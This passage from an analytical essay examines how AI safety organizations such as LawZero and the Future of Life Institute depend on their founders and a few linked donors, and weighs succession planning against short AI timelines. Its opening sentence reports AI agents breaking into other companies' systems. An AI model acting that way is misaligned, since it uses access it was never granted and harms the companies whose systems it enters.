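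Journalists still interview Tegmark. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, he was the guest on Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. The presenter introduced him as an MIT professor before mentioning the institute. But much of the institute's influence comes from the people and organizations that sign its statements. Its 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems collected more than 33,000 signatures. In March 2026, Bengio and more than 150 organizations signed its declaration on AI.

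The institute's money depends more on a few donors than on Tegmark. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum network, gave it $665.8 million in cryptocurrency, according to Longterm Wiki. The site puts the institute's 2024 expenses at $17.4 million and its income at $21.3 million, but it compiles its summaries by machine, so these figures may contain errors. Buterin's gift would cover about 38 years of spending at the 2024 rate, but it is unclear how much of it remains or how much the institute could sell the cryptocurrency for.

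If Tegmark gave up the chair, the institute would probably lose little besides some press attention. If Aguirre left soon afterwards, it could have real trouble. New board members from outside the founding group would make that less likely, particularly if they led the search for his successor.

### Young organizations, shared donors and rival employers

None of these organizations has had as long to prepare as Montreal did before Penfield retired. LawZero was eighteen months old in December 2026, too young to have former staff who have made careers elsewhere and could return to lead it, as Rasmussen did in Montreal. Many of the Norwegian firms that suffered when their founder died were just as young, and the larger version of that study suggests that a few more years would not remove the risk.

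The four organizations also draw on donors who know one another and whose decisions are connected. Tallinn sits on the Future of Life Institute's board, and both he and the institute have backed LawZero. Longterm Wiki's figures imply that he gave about $44 million to AI safety in 2024. Coefficient Giving supports LawZero and, under its old name, was the main donor to the Future of Humanity Institute. Research has relied on a few large donors before. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for both Penfield's building and Lazarsfeld's radio study, but brain surgery and radio audiences had little to do with each other, so a change of mind about one need not have affected the other. A donor who lost faith in AI safety research could withdraw from several of these organizations in the same year.

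Connected donors can also help a successor. A foundation that employs people who know the field can judge a new director on the research, whereas Edelman's donors seem to have given because of him. The foundation might even prefer a less famous director who communicates better. LawZero is safer with funding from Coefficient Giving than with the same amount from Bengio's personal admirers.

Losing a founder suddenly is more dangerous because AI companies compete for many of the same researchers. Turner's move from CHAI to DeepMind is an ordinary career step, and people also move in the other direction, as Kim did from xAI. But a researcher who chose working with Bengio over a company's offer would have much less reason to refuse the next offer if Bengio were gone. Output declined gradually after a star biologist's death, but an AI safety organization could lose its best people within months.

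AI safety changes so quickly that staff could not rely for long on a founder's last ideas. Mazeika told IT Brew that the share of a set of freelance jobs that the best AI agents could complete had risen from 2.5 percent to about a fifth in the year to October 2026. A yeast laboratory might work usefully for three years on questions its dead founder had chosen, but some of an AI safety founder's questions could be out of date after one.

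### How serious is the weakness?

One view is that dependence on one person is a serious defect, and that donors should insist an organization fix it before they give more. The best evidence for this view is what happens to firms after their founders die, and the Neurosciences Institute illustrates it well. Losing its founder would be especially risky for LawZero, which will need far more money just when a successor would still be getting to know donors.

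One argument for relying on a founder is that LawZero would not exist without Bengio. His name attracted the donors, and an unknown director with the same plan probably could not have raised $30 million in 2025. Nonprofit Quarterly also warned that a founder can hand over too early, before anyone else knows why the project takes the form it does.

That reply explains convincingly how LawZero began, but not why Bengio should still be its only strong link with donors in 2027. Ramadori and the research deputies could join his meetings with donors without making him any less useful. A donor would be wrong to refuse LawZero money because it depends on Bengio, but by the second grant could reasonably ask what the organization has done to reduce that dependence.

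### If the decisive years are near

Some people in AI safety would say that succession planning is a luxury. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, puts it above 50 percent. These are personal estimates. But if the next few years will decide the outcome, a week of Bengio's research now could matter more than a smooth handover in 2035.

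Soares applies the same reasoning to his own life. In IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, he says he is not saving for retirement and has not paid into his pension account for a decade. An institute that put off succession planning in 2016 for this reason would now have a founder ten years older and still no successor. Short timelines can justify one postponement after another, though Soares may still be right about the risk, since a danger can be real before it arrives.

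A rough calculation helps to show when postponement makes sense. Suppose a founder has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, through illness, a quarrel or another job. Suppose that an unprepared organization would then do half as much useful work for the rest of the period that matters, and that preparation would halve this loss. Over a period of T years, preparation saves roughly:

0.05 × ½ × ½ × T²/2 years of the organization's work

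The period is squared because a longer one gives the founder more time to leave and puts more work at risk afterwards. Suppose that preparing takes 5 percent of a year's work, or about two and a half weeks. If only the next two years matter, preparation saves a little over one week, which is less than it takes. If the next five matter, it saves seven or eight weeks. Preparation breaks even at about three years.

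Each of these inputs is a guess, and the 5 percent figure should be much higher for a founder who is seriously ill or quarrelling with a host. But the result suggests that doing nothing is justified only if timelines are very short. The calculation also treats every year as equally important, so if the last year is the decisive one, it understates the harm of losing the founder just before it. A search as long as the Center for Global Development's would also take up more than a third of a three-year timetable.

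Short timelines might justify skipping preparation that takes a lot of time or money, such as spending a year training a successor or building an endowment instead of hiring researchers. They do not justify skipping simple steps, such as giving someone else authority to sign contracts and speak to donors if the founder falls ill. Timelines can also lengthen. In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both called for slower development. If the companies did slow down, the period that matters would be longer and the case for preparing successors stronger.

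### If people and methods move on

The remaining position is that these organizations don't need to survive. A founder who cares about making AI safe might be content for LawZero to close in 2030 if AI companies had adopted Scientist AI by then. CHAI's alumni would keep working if the centre closed tomorrow, and other researchers could keep running CheatBench without CAIS. The Future of Humanity Institute's ideas and people spread widely, although its closure was not a good model for others.

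This works best for methods that other people can use without asking the founder, so it suits a published proof or a benchmark better than a half-finished research programme. It also works better if staff have time to leave together, as GovAI's did, because people who leave one at a time are more likely to end up on unrelated projects.

The main difficulty is that many of the researchers would naturally move to AI companies. Someone who moved from LawZero to Google could still do good alignment work, as Turner presumably does. But some of what these organizations do requires independence from the companies. In late 2026 CAIS published a statement called "Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company", and Anthropic's employees could hardly have published that and kept their jobs. A company would not take over the Future of Life Institute's campaigns for a pause either. Bengio has asked people to leave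 the leading AI companies, so he would probably not consider it a success if his staff moved there.

Independent organizations could hire some of LawZero's staff. LawZero's team page lists among its outside affiliates the heads of METR and Transluce, two research organizations, and the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. If such organizations could afford and wanted to hire the whole team, closing LawZero once Bengio is gone might do the field little harm. If they could take only two or three people, most of the team would have to either join a company or change subjects.
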